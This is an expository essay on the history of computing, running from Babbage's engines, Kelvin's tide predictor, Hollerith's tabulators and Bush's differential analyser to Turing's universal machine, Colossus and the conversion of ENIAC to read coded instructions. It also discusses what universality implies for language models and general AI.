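# General-purpose and specialised machines: the history of computing and what it implies for AI

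## What makes a machine special-purpose, programmable or universal

A general-purpose computer is one that people can switch to a very different task by changing its program. The same laptop can run a flight simulator and then a set of accounts without any change to its hardware. Early calculating machines each did one kind of calculation, and computers that could take any task replaced them only between the 1940s and the 1960s. Artificial intelligence has since gone through a change that looks very similar. For decades researchers built a separate program for each task, such as playing chess or reading handwriting. Now a single model can write code, translate and prove theorems, and people can switch it between these tasks with a sentence of instruction.

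A general AI system might be a further step of the same sort as the general-purpose computer, a bigger step, or a different kind of thing. Which of these it is depends a good deal on what "general" means. The word has several meanings in computing, and economists use it in another sense, for technologies such as electricity that spread through most of an economy.

The computer scientist Michael Nielsen, in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, compares a computer to a car that can also turn into a bicycle, an aeroplane or a spaceship. He traces this flexibility to two properties. Computers are programmable, meaning that a suitable sequence of instructions changes what they do. They are also universal, meaning that with the right program and enough memory and time, they can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A machine can be programmable without being universal.

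### One job on three machines

A special-purpose machine is one whose construction fixes the kind of task it does. One example is a machine that prints a table of the squares (1, 4, 9, 16, 25). The gaps between the squares are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each gap is 2 more than the one before, so the machine needs only a printer and two sets of adding wheels. One set adds 2 to the gap, and the other adds the gap to the latest square. This machine can't produce a table of the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125). The gaps between the cubes are 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which increase by a constant 6. Each new cube therefore takes three additions, and someone would have to build in a third set of wheels.

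A programmable machine for printing mathematical tables has parts that add, multiply and print, and a punched tape that sets the order in which they work. The tape for squares holds four instructions: take the number n, multiply it by n, print the result, and add 1 to n. The ends of the tape are glued together, so the machine repeats these instructions for each entry. To print cubes, the user punches a new tape with one more multiplication, without changing the machine's parts.

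This machine is poorly suited to some other jobs, such as finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 36. An old method is to keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Here that takes three subtractions and leaves 12, but for 48 and 35 it takes nine. Nobody can punch the right number of subtractions without doing the calculation first, and which number to subtract from which changes along the way. The machine lacks a conditional branch, an instruction that makes the next step depend on a result just computed. With one, it could print the answer and stop if the numbers are equal, and otherwise go back and subtract again. Adding a conditional branch is the usual way to turn a machine that repeats a fixed routine into a universal one, though mathematicians later found roundabout ways to do without it on some early machines.

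A universal, or Turing-complete, machine can carry out any computation another machine can, given a description of it and enough time and memory. Switching from squares to cubes requires changing only the program, as it does on the machine with the tape, but the universal machine can also do jobs that the tape machine can't. If the user describes the squares machine wheel by wheel, the universal machine can work through the description and print what the squares machine would have printed. It can do the same with a description of the cubes machine or of a machine that plays chess.

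### Turing's machine of 1936

The discovery that a single machine could do this came from mathematical logic. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) asked whether a mechanical method could determine if any given statement in a certain system of logic was provable. To show that no such method existed, he first had to define a mechanical method. He started from a person doing sums in a child's squared exercise book and reduced the process to a machine with very few parts.

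The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states, and a table of rules covers the combinations of state and scanned symbol that it will meet. Each rule fixes what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. With his letters for the states changed to numbers, its table is this:

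| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1 on a blank tape. It prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it moves right again without printing and enters state 3. It then prints 1, moves right, skips another square and returns to state 1, where it prints the next 0. Turing left the alternate squares empty because his larger machines needed them for rough notes.

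Nothing in this run depends on what the head finds, since every square it meets is blank. An adding machine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) does use its input. It represents a number by a row of 1s, one more than the number itself, so 3 is four 1s and 4 is five, with a single 0 between the two rows. To add them, the machine erases the leftmost 1 and moves right, leaving each 1 it scans unchanged. When it reaches the 0, it replaces it with a 1 and changes state. Then it returns to the left end and erases one more 1, leaving eight, which stand for 7. The same rules add numbers of any size because the machine's next move depends on the symbol under the head, which is the simplest form of conditional branch. The American logician Emil Post published an almost identical scheme in the same year, with a human worker in place of the machine, and made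 the branch a separate instruction. In De Mol's description, the worker checks whether a box is marked and follows one direction if it is and another if it is not.

### How one machine imitates the rest

Each of these machines is special-purpose, since its table fixes what it does. Turing then rewrote the table in a form that a machine could read. He numbered the states and symbols, and wrote each state as D followed by that many As and each symbol as D followed by that many Cs, with a bare D for a blank. The top line of the table above (in state 1, on a blank, print 0, move right, enter state 2) becomes DADDCRDAA. The four lines, joined with semicolons, describe the whole machine. Turing then replaced each letter and semicolon with a digit, which turned the description of the machine that prints 0s and 1s into a single 47-digit number beginning 3133253117.

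A universal machine starts with such a description on its tape. Further along the tape, it keeps a running record, in the same letters, of the imitated machine's tape, head position and state. In De Mol's account, the universal machine first marks the state and scanned symbol in the latest entry of the record. It compares them, letter by letter, with the opening of each rule in turn until it finds a match. If the imitated machine is in state 2 on a blank square, for instance, the universal machine looks for a rule that opens DAAD. It then marks the rest of that rule, which holds the symbol to print, the move and the next state. It prints a 0 or a 1 if the rule calls for one, copies out a new entry with the rule's changes made, and begins again. All of this is finding, comparing, marking and copying letters, and Turing showed how to build each of these operations out of ordinary rules.

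The universal machine's own table never changes. Turing wrote that the rules on its tape could be "taken out and exchanged" for others, which changes the machine's entire behaviour. In modern terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, an ordinary Turing machine's table corresponds to a program and the universal machine to the computer that runs it. A program is then data that other programs can copy and alter.

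A universal machine can also be very simple. Turing's table for his ran to several pages, but later researchers found universal machines with as few as 15 states and two symbols.

### The Church-Turing thesis

A universal machine can imitate every other Turing machine. Whether it can also do every possible calculation is a separate question, usually answered with the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the Princeton logician Alonzo Church. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following exact rules with pencil and paper, without needing insight and with no limit on time or paper.

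The thesis equates an everyday idea with an exact one, and Turing thought that all arguments for it were fundamentally "appeals to intuition". His main argument was about the human clerk, who in 1936 was called a "computer". A clerk can take in only so many symbols at a glance, can alter them only one at a time, and can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states of mind. A machine can match the clerk in each respect. The logician Kurt Gödel, who otherwise admired the analysis, objected to the claim about states of mind, arguing that a mind keeps developing and its states may multiply without limit. The thesis is also supported by Church's earlier and very different definition of calculation, through repeated substitution in formulas, which proved to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's. The other serious definitions proposed since cover the same functions too, and nobody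 has produced a rule-bound calculation that a Turing machine cannot do.

The Church-Turing thesis is narrower than people often assume, and even a universal machine cannot do everything. Turing proved in the same paper that no Turing machine can determine, from the description of any Turing machine it is given, whether that machine will ever print a 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) points out that Church and Turing argued only about people working by rote. The thesis therefore does not establish that a computer can simulate a brain, although the philosopher John Searle thought it did. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical system, brains included, depends on the laws of physics and is still open.

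### In principle and at a bearable cost

The thesis also doesn't cover how much time or memory a computation needs. Turing put no limit on either, and some calculations that his machines can do in principle would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, observes that almost every problem people want to solve is computable in Turing's sense, so the question is which ones are feasible. One of his examples is the search for a mathematical proof up to 1,000 symbols long. A computer could check every string of 1,000 binary symbols, but there are 2<sup>1000</sup> of them, a number of about 300 digits, and the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

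The "extended" Church-Turing thesis is about efficiency, but it is much weaker than it sounds. The thesis is that if some device solves a problem in a certain number of steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most a fixed power of that number. Quantum computers may refute even this. If the thesis holds and the power is 2, a job that takes the device a million steps could take the Turing machine up to a million million. At a million steps a second, the device would finish in one second and the Turing machine in eleven and a half days. The theory treats both machines as efficient, even though the difference would matter to a customer.

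The work people must do to program a machine also matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in 1963 that Turing machines were "very poor in their control structure". The adding machine above, for example, needs four states and many moves back and forth to add 3 and 4. Two machines can both be universal even if one takes a morning to program and the other takes a year. A universal machine is therefore general-purpose, in the sense used at the start, only if people can move it between tasks easily enough to do so in practice.

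An AI model that runs on a computer is a program for a universal machine, so it cannot compute anything that the computer could not already compute. If general AI is an advance on the general-purpose computer, the advance must be in which tasks it does well, how fast it does them, and how little work it requires from its users.

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece joins the input for the next. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) shows that this loop can simulate a universal Turing machine. The proof uses a Lag system, an old scheme in which each rule matches the symbols at the front of a string, adds one or two symbols at the back and moves along. A set of 2,027 such rules is enough for the simulation, and the researchers found a prompt under which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule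 correctly.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, cut the rules to 1,857 and got the same result from one of Meta's Llama 4 models. They then tested untrained models, whose internal numbers were still random. Without changing these models, they trained separate small networks to find a code that translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs that produce the right responses. The untrained models also ran all 1,857 rules if they were above a certain size, which varied with their design.

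The model's only part in the demonstration is to reproduce a look-up table of 1,857 lines. The loop and the ever-growing string supply the rest, and in the untrained case the search for a code accounts for much of the result. Universality requires so little of the model that even a random network can meet the requirement. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds no computing power and instead makes a model easier to program, until ordinary language is enough. They also argue that the failures other researchers have reported, in planning or logic for example, cannot come from any inherent limit on what the models can compute. This is right in principle, but a model that could plan only by simulating a Turing machine symbol by symbol would be useless for planning.

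Well-informed people still confuse the two questions. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that in December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, called the generality of human intelligence an illusion. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but held that brains and today's large AI models are general "in the Turing Machine sense", meaning that they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

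LeCun's chess players are evidence about efficiency, while Hassabis's Turing machines concern what is possible in principle, so both men could be right. Hassabis made a stronger argument when he added that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and the 747, because brains did this within their actual limits. His appeal to Turing is also incomplete. A universal machine carries out whatever table somebody puts on its tape, but it need not be able to work out the table for cubes from a few examples.

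## Machines built for one kind of calculation, 1820s to 1942

The builders of early calculating machines designed each mechanism to do one kind of calculation. The English mathematician Charles Babbage began the first large project of this kind in 1821, to calculate printed tables of logarithms, sines and many other values. Navigators, astronomers and insurers relied on these tables, and clerks had to calculate every entry by hand.

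The grandest tables came from France, where Gaspard de Prony had organised the work like a factory. According to an 1822 letter from Babbage to the president of the Royal Society, five or six mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators used them to work out starting values. Sixty to eighty people, few of whom knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, then filled in the rest by adding and subtracting. Babbage thought a machine could do this last group's job and cut the staff from 96 to 12.

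### Tables made by addition alone

He called it the Difference Engine, after the method of differences that de Prony's clerks used. One of the tables that Babbage's small trial model produced in 1822 was for the formula x² + x + 41:

| x | x² + x + 41 | Gap to the next value (first difference) | Gap between the gaps (second difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
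| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

Each new entry takes two additions, as on the machine for squares, and no multiplication, even though the formula contains a square. The operator needs only the three numbers in the top row. Adding the first difference to 41 gives 43, and adding the second difference to the first gives 4, which is the first difference for the next round.

Subtraction removes the square. The gap between the entry for x and the entry for x + 1 is (x + 1)² + (x + 1) + 41 − (x² + x + 41), or 2x + 2, and consecutive gaps always differ by 2. Each round of subtraction lowers the highest power of x by one, which is why the cubes needed three rounds and a formula with x⁶ in it needs six. The differences of logarithms and sines never become constant, but formulas built from powers of x can match these functions closely over a short stretch. The operator then has to start again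 from a new point before the error grows too large (Rojas, 2023, *How Charles Babbage Invented the Computer*).

Addition also suited the engine's gearwheels, which add more easily than they multiply or divide, according to the Computer History Museum's *How it Works*. The engine represented each number as a column of wheels, one per digit. The trial model worked out thirty entries of the table above in two and a half minutes. A friend of Babbage's who copied down the results kept ahead of the machine until the entries reached four digits.

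The operator could tabulate the squares, the cubes or x² + x + 41 on the same engine by changing the starting numbers, but the number of columns was fixed. Babbage planned six columns of differences for the full-size machine, so x⁶ was the highest power it could handle exactly. The engine also had to go through a table in order. Babbage warned in *Difference Engine No. I* that it was "not intended to answer special questions", such as a request for the thirtieth entry alone.

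The British government paid for the full-size engine, which needed 25,000 parts. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, the toolmaker Joseph Clement stopped work in 1833 in a dispute over the cost of moving his workshop. By then he had assembled a seventh of the calculating section. The Treasury's final bill was £17,500, the price of 22 steam locomotives. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a father and son in Stockholm, finished their own difference engines in the 1850s. The one they supplied to the British General Register Office needed constant care, and both men died bankrupt.

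### Tides from pulleys

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had more success with a machine that added up waves. The height of the sea at a port is roughly the sum of many regular rises and falls, called constituents, each of which follows from some motion of the moon or sun. The main lunar constituent peaks about every 12 hours and 25 minutes and the main solar one every 12 hours. When their peaks coincide the port has a high spring tide, and about a week later they partly cancel. Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, gives the sum as

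h(t) = h₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + h₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

where t is the time. Each constituent has a speed ω, a size h and a delay g.

Kelvin's tide predictor, first built in the 1870s, has a rotating crank for each constituent. A pin on the crank slides in a horizontal slot, and the slotted piece can move only up and down, so it smoothly raises and lowers a pulley as the crank turns. A wire fixed at one end passes over and under all the pulleys in turn and holds a pen at the other. Each pulley takes up or lets out wire, and the pen moves by the combined amount as it draws the tide on a moving strip of paper.

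The speeds are the same in every port because they come from astronomy. Kelvin's colleague Edward Roberts fixed them in the machine through the number of teeth on each gear. The sizes and delays differ from port to port, so the operator set each size by moving the pin nearer to the crank's centre or further out, and each delay by choosing the crank's starting angle. Kelvin said that, once set, the machine could run off a year of tides for any port in about four hours, according to Stony Brook University.

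An operator could therefore switch from predicting Liverpool's tides to Bombay's by changing a few dozen settings, but an engineer had to build in another crank and pulley to add a constituent. The first machine had ten constituents, and the largest, a seven-tonne German one, had 62. Engineers built over 30 of these machines. The United States used one with 37 constituents from 1912 to 1965, well after electronic computers had appeared.

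### Counting a nation

Some large jobs needed hardly any mathematics. American clerks took most of the 1880s to tabulate the 1880 census, and the population was growing. Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked on that census, proposed recording each person on a punched card and counting the cards electrically. The Census Office tested his system against two hand methods in 1889, using returns from St Louis. Punching the cards took about 72 hours, less time than either hand method needed to copy the same data. Tabulating them took about five and a half hours, compared with more than 44 hours for the faster hand method.

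For the 1890 census, clerks punched a card for each of about 63 million people, with the position of each hole recording a detail such as age, birthplace or occupation. An operator placed each card in a press and lowered a set of spring-loaded pins onto it. Any pin that passed through a hole dipped into a small cup of mercury and completed an electric circuit, which advanced a dial by one. Each machine had 40 dials. Electricians could also connect the circuits through relays, which are electrically operated switches, so that a dial advanced only for a combination of details, such as a married woman born in Germany. The same currents opened the lid of one box in a cabinet, so the operator knew where to file the card for the next count.

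Hollerith had wired his tabulators for census cards, and a different set of counts meant rewiring them. Censuses came only once every ten years, so he also built tabulators for railways and other businesses. These could add the numbers punched on cards, and from 1906 they had a panel of plugs and sockets that let a clerk change which card columns went to which counter by moving a few wires. This made the tabulator programmable in a small way, but it still only counted, added and sorted, and a total could not change what the machine did next. Hollerith's company later became part of IBM.

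### A wheel on a disc

The differential analyser, which Vannevar Bush and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed in 1931, was much more flexible. It solved differential equations, which describe how fast things change and are used throughout physics and engineering. Solving one usually means integrating, or adding up a rate that keeps changing. For example, integrating a car's speed over a trip gives the distance it covered.

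Bush's machine integrated with a small upright wheel that rested on a flat, turning disc. If the wheel has a radius of one inch and stands three inches from the disc's centre, one turn of the disc turns the wheel three times. At half that distance, the wheel turns one and a half times. If the disc turns at a constant rate while a screw slides it sideways to keep the wheel's distance from the centre proportional to the car's speed, the wheel's speed is also proportional to the car's, and its total number of turns gives the distance covered. In symbols, when the disc turns by a small amount dx, a wheel of radius r at distance y from the centre turns by y dx/r, so over the whole run it turns by (1/r)∫y dx.

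The analyser had six of these integrators, connected by long shafts and gears. Calculating the motion of a weight bouncing on a spring took two. The weight's acceleration is proportional to its position, but in the opposite direction. The first integrator turned acceleration into speed, and the second turned speed into position. A shaft then carried the position through a reversing gear and back to the first integrator, where it served as the acceleration. Once the operators had set the starting position and speed, a motor turned the shafts and a pen plotted the weight's motion.

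Kelvin had seen in 1876 that integrators could drive one another, but an integrator's wheel slips if it has to push anything heavy. Bush's group solved the problem with a torque amplifier, a device that copied the wheel's turning with far more force.

Operators could change the analyser's starting values quickly, but for a new equation they had to rearrange its shafts and gears with spanners, which could take days. It is hard to say whether that counts as programming the machine or rebuilding it. Engineers and physicists used the analyser to study power networks and the paths of cosmic rays. The US Army used copies to calculate artillery tables, and later funded the electronic calculator ENIAC for the same job. "Special-purpose" and "general" are better seen as two ends of a scale. The tide predictor could handle only tides, though for any port, while the analyser could handle any process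 whose equations fitted on six integrators, to an accuracy of roughly one part in a thousand.

The differential analyser had limits that adding integrators would not have removed. Claude Shannon, who had run the machine as a student, worked out in 1941 which curves an analyser of any size could draw. They include powers, sines and logarithms, but not the gamma function, a curve that passes through the products 1, 1 × 2, 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. The analyser was also no use for finding the largest number that divides both 48 and 36, because that takes exact whole numbers and a choice at every step.

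### Twenty-nine equations at once

John Atanasoff, a physicist at Iowa State College, needed to solve large sets of simultaneous equations. He estimated that a skilled person with a desk calculator would need about eight hours to solve eight equations with eight unknowns, and 125 hours to solve twenty equations with twenty unknowns. Between 1939 and 1942, he and his student Clifford Berry built an electronic machine for this one task.

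The Atanasoff-Berry Computer solved simultaneous equations by elimination, the method taught in schools. For example, if 6x + y = 20 and 2x + 3y = 12, subtracting the second equation from the first three times removes x and leaves −8y = −16, so y is 2 and x is 3. The machine held the numbers of two equations as electric charges on two rotating drums, and about 300 vacuum tubes did the arithmetic on a whole equation at once. It subtracted one equation from the other until the coefficient of the chosen unknown changed sign, then shifted by a binary place and began adding back, repeating this process until the coefficient reached zero.

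The machine's next step could therefore depend on a result, but only in this one routine, which the builders had wired in. The user could enter up to 29 equations and change the numbers in them. A full set took 406 eliminations. The drums had room for only two equations, so the machine recorded each new one on a card by burning holes with sparks, and an operator fed the cards back in later. The card system made an error every ten thousand or hundred thousand holes, which was enough to spoil a large problem. Atanasoff left for war work in 1942, and nobody put the machine to regular use.

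### The exception: Babbage's Analytical Engine

A century earlier, Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine. While working on the Difference Engine, he saw that it could calculate far more if its results were fed back into it, or, as he put it, if the machine could eat its own tail. From 1834 he developed this idea into the Analytical Engine.

Every column in the Difference Engine both held a number and added to it, so every column needed its own mechanism for carrying tens. Rojas explains that this would have made a machine that held many numbers expensive and slow. Babbage therefore designed columns that only held numbers, which he called the store, and put all the arithmetic in one place, the mill. The store was to hold a thousand numbers of fifty digits each.

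Babbage borrowed the controls from the Jacquard loom, in which a chain of punched cards determines the pattern of the cloth. To calculate (ab + c)d, the operator strings together three operation cards, for multiply, add and multiply. Each operation card has three variable cards, two to select the columns of the store that supply the numbers and one to select the column that receives the result. The mill multiplies a by b and returns the product to the store, then fetches it again to add c, and then multiplies by d. The same cards work for any values of a, b, c and d. Babbage wrote in *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* that once the cards are in place "the engine is special for that particular formula", and he imagined a library of cards for thousands of others.

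When Babbage presented the design in Turin in 1840, the physicist Ottaviano Mossotti asked how a machine could choose between two courses if the right one depended on results that nobody yet knew. Babbage's answer relied on the carrying mechanism. If a column has fallen to 423 and the mill subtracts 511, the wheels run back past zero and show a long row of 9s ending in 912. The carry off the top of the column moves an arm, which can then wind the chain of cards forward to a new set or back to an earlier one.

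This is a conditional branch, and it would have let the engine use repeated subtraction to find the largest number that divides both 48 and 36. Babbage wrote in 1864 that the cards could go either way "to any extent", but Rojas reports that it is still uncertain whether the design allowed jumps in both directions. Historians usually count the engine as the first design for a universal machine, and the physicist David Deutsch has used it as an example of a sudden jump to universality.

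The mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an Italian engineer's account of the Turin meetings and in 1843 added notes three times as long. *Notes by the Translator* says that the Difference Engine can "do nothing but add", while the Analytical Engine keeps its operations separate from the numbers they work on. From this she concluded that the Analytical Engine "might act upon other things besides number". She suggested that it might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form that suited its operations. People would first have to find the rules of harmony and encode them. Still, the Computer History Museum judges that Babbage himself never saw as clearly as Lovelace did that the engine might work on more than numbers.

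### Why nobody built it

Poor precision in Victorian workshops can't have been the main reason Babbage never finished his engines, although it is the usual explanation and *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) gives it as one of the reasons. Clement's fragment of the Difference Engine still works, and the Science Museum in London finished a complete Difference Engine in 2002 from Babbage's drawings of the 1840s. That design has 8,000 parts, according to Swade's *Automatic Computation*. The Analytical Engine would have been much larger, with 50,000 number wheels in the store alone.

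Money and Babbage's own habits were bigger obstacles. He kept improving the plans and, according to Rojas, never seriously tried to build the whole machine. The government had already lost £17,500 on his first engine. In 1842 the prime minister, Robert Peel, asked what he could do "to get rid of Mr. Babbage and his calculating machine" (Computer History Museum, *Robert Peel (Prime Minister)*), and official funding ended that year. Leading astronomers also saw no need for new tables.

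In 1878, seven years after Babbage's death, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether to build the engine. Its report, which Ptak (2019) reproduces, called the design "not more than a theoretical possibility" and put the cost in the tens of thousands of pounds. The committee was sure a working engine would be useful but could not recommend building one. It suggested that someone might instead adapt parts of the design into two cheaper machines, one only for multiplying and the other for solving simultaneous equations, which Atanasoff took on sixty years later.

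### Why one job per machine made sense

Hooker argues that early computers were specialised because they were expensive and lacked software that could be used across tasks, not because their designers thought specialised machines were better. This fits Babbage, who wanted a general-purpose machine but couldn't pay for one. The 1878 committee, however, saw an advantage in specialisation itself. It expected the Difference Engine to do better than the Analytical Engine on tables suited to the method of differences, and held that making a machine more adjustable always makes it less suited to any particular job.

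With gears, that freedom required a lot of extra machinery. A machine that could take any formula needed enough columns for the largest one, plus the cards and levers to control them. Most of these parts would stand idle during a simple job. A builder who knew the job in advance could leave out the parts it didn't need.

Specialisation also required lasting demand for the same kind of result. Ports needed new tide tables every year, and the speeds of the sun and moon stayed the same, so a machine with those speeds cut into its gears could remain useful for half a century. Demand for Hollerith's tabulators was less steady, so he had to make them easier to switch between jobs.

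The last reason was the lack of fast memory. A programmable machine has to fetch each instruction and each number, then store the result. In a special-purpose machine, the result is already where the next step needs it. Each column of the Difference Engine sat beside the one it added to, and the tide predictor's wire added the movements of all its pulleys at once. The Analytical Engine would have had to move every number between store and mill, and even by Babbage's optimistic estimate it would have done one long multiplication a minute. Vacuum tubes could do arithmetic thousands of times faster than gears, but that helped a programmable machine little if its instructions still came from cards or paper tape.

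## From rewired calculators to stored programs, 1941 to 1949

Engineers solved the problem of slow instructions during the 1940s, but not at the first attempt. Between 1941 and 1945, teams in Germany, Britain and the United States built four machines that could each run a long series of operations without help. People have described all four as early computers, but users gave them new tasks in very different ways.

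| Machine | Purpose | How people gave it a task | Could users program a conditional branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 (Berlin, 1941) | Engineering calculations, especially for aircraft | Punched instructions in a strip of film | No |
| Colossus (England, 1944) | Breaking a German teleprinter cipher | Loaded a message tape and set plugs and switches | No |
| Harvard Mark I (United States, 1944) | Long scientific calculations and tables | Punched instructions in paper tape | No, an operator had to step in |
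| ENIAC (United States, 1945) | Artillery firing tables | Ran cables between units and set switches | Yes |

### Calculators run by tape

Konrad Zuse, a civil engineer who worked for a Berlin aircraft company, thought the long calculations in his profession were beneath a human being. He built the Z3 largely with money from Germany's aeronautical research institute. It had about 2,000 relays, stored 64 numbers and did roughly one operation a second. To add two numbers, the user punched four instructions: load the first number from the store, load the second, add them, and store the result. Other instructions made the machine subtract, multiply, divide, take a square root or display a number. The Z3 did only a few test calculations before bombs destroyed it in 1943.

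The Harvard Mark I was much larger. IBM built it for Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist who wanted it for the heavy numerical work of his field. To repeat a block of instructions, the staff punched it again further along the tape or glued the ends of the tape into a loop. If the next step depended on a result, an operator could read the result and act on it. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), observe that such interruptions were workable on a slow machine. A multiplication on the Mark I took several seconds, so a pause for a human decision added relatively little delay. An electronic machine could have done thousands of operations during the same pause.

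### Colossus and its fixed routine

Colossus was electronic, but it avoided the problem by having no list of instructions to read. Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the British Post Office, designed it for the codebreakers at Bletchley Park. They were attacking a German cipher machine that scrambled teleprinter messages with twelve wheels, and they needed to find each wheel's starting position for a message.

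The twelve wheels had too many combinations to try. The mathematician Bill Tutte found that the correct settings of two wheels left a faint statistical trace in two of the message's five channels. These wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so the codebreakers had only 41 × 31, or 1,271, combinations to test. Colossus could test them all in less than an hour. It read the message from a loop of paper tape at up to 5,000 characters a second, while its circuits imitated the two wheels, and counted how often the changes in the message matched the changes in the wheels. After each full turn of the loop, it printed the count and the wheel positions if the count had passed a threshold. It then moved a wheel on by one place and started again.

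Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, used declassified documents to establish how much of this routine the operators could change. With plugs and switches, the operators selected the wheels and channels to compare, the logical tests to apply and the counters to record the results. They could also ignore the wheels and have Colossus count the letters in a message. But Flowers had built the order of the steps into the circuits, and only engineers could alter it. Haigh and Priestley compare the operators to someone who picks a cycle on a washing machine. They conclude that Colossus was not programmable, and that it was not a computer either, because its only arithmetic was counting.

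In *The Design of Colossus* (1983), Flowers credited the machine with most, if not all, of the essential features of a modern computer, and treated its switches as a form of programming. His disagreement with Haigh and Priestley is partly over words. But if a programmable machine is one whose sequence of operations people can change without rebuilding it, Haigh and Priestley are right that Colossus was not programmable. Users could specify what the machine counted, but not what it did next. A total could determine whether the machine printed a result, but users could not feed that total into a further calculation.

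### Thirty seconds for a shell

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, because the Army's staff could not produce firing tables fast enough. A firing table shows gunners how high to aim for a given distance, with corrections for conditions such as wind, and each new combination of gun and shell required its own. Air resistance varies with a shell's speed in a way that no simple formula captures, so people had to calculate each trajectory in small steps. For every fraction of a second, they calculated the resistance from the speed, then the new speed from the resistance, and then the new position, which added up to hundreds of multiplications for a single trajectory.

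These are the figures usually quoted for a flight of 60 seconds, with the time that 3,000 such flights would take, which is about the number in one firing table:

| Method | One trajectory | 3,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a desk calculator | 20 hours | 30 years of full-time work |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | One month, day and night |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 25 hours |

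ENIAC could calculate a shell's trajectory before a real shell would have landed, but setting up the machine could take as long as three weeks. This was acceptable for firing tables because the staff could run thousands of trajectories on one set-up, changing only the starting values. For a one-off problem that needed an hour of calculation, the set-up was almost all of the work.

### A new machine for every problem

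J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly designed ENIAC at the University of Pennsylvania between 1943 and 1945. It consisted of a roomful of separate calculating units, many of which could work at once. Twenty of these units, called accumulators, each held a ten-digit number and could add another number to it. Other units multiplied, divided or handled punched cards.

Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (2014) explains how the staff made these units work together. A unit did nothing until a pulse arrived at one of its control inputs. The pulse carried no number or code and served only to start the unit. Switches that the staff had set for that input determined what the unit did. When it finished, it could send a pulse along a cable to the units that came next.

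To make a table of squares, for example, ENIAC's staff could have used one accumulator for the gap between squares and another for the latest square. A first pulse would add 2 to the gap accumulator. A second pulse would go to both accumulators, with their switches set so that the gap accumulator sent its number and the other added it to the latest square. A cable back to the start would repeat the routine, and a unit called the master programmer would count the repetitions. For cubes, the staff would have needed a third accumulator, which they could have connected with cables, whereas an engineer would have had to add a set of wheels to the special-purpose machine for squares.

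ENIAC could also branch. The sign of a number left an accumulator as electrical pulses, like its digits. Through an adapter, the staff could send those pulses to a control input, so that the sign of a result determined what the machine did next. This was clumsy because each test tied up one of the accumulator's outputs and one of the master programmer's ten counters, which the program also needed for its loops. The accumulators together had 240 sets of program switches, and the multiplier had 24. A program could run out of any of these resources while others were still free.

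The Army had paid for ENIAC to calculate firing tables, but the war ended before the machine was ready. Its first job, in December 1945, was a calculation for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about a proposed hydrogen bomb. ENIAC was therefore not limited to its original task, but it had to be set up for each new one. W. Barkley Fritz, who worked on ENIAC for the Army, later compared each set-up to building "a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC component parts".

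### The last rewiring

In 1947, John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised Los Alamos, wanted to simulate nuclear chain reactions using the Monte Carlo method. This method follows individual neutrons and uses random numbers to decide what happens to each one, so the program needs many branches. Von Neumann was building a computer at Princeton, but it would not be ready for years. ENIAC was available, and that spring he realised that its staff could wire it up one last time, to do nothing but read coded instructions and carry them out.

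Adele Goldstine, who had written ENIAC's manual, worked out the first full plan by July. She put the instructions on the three function tables, which were large banks of ten-position switches. The designers had intended these for tables of numbers, and ENIAC could look up any line of them at electronic speed. Each switch held one digit, each instruction began with a two-digit code, and each line had room for up to six codes. After several revisions, the converted machine ran a program like this:

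1. One accumulator held the number of the current line, and ENIAC read that line from the function table.
2. A new unit, the converter, took a two-digit code and sent a pulse down the wire for that code.
3. The wire led to switches and cables that the staff had set permanently, and these made the other units carry out the instruction.
4. When ENIAC reached the end of the line, the line number went up by one and the process began again.

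Under Goldstine's plan, the accumulators now had fixed roles. Eight did arithmetic, three kept the machine's place in the program and nine stored numbers. Numbers moved to and from the store through accumulator 15. A "talk" instruction copied a stored number into it, and a "listen" instruction copied its contents back to the store.

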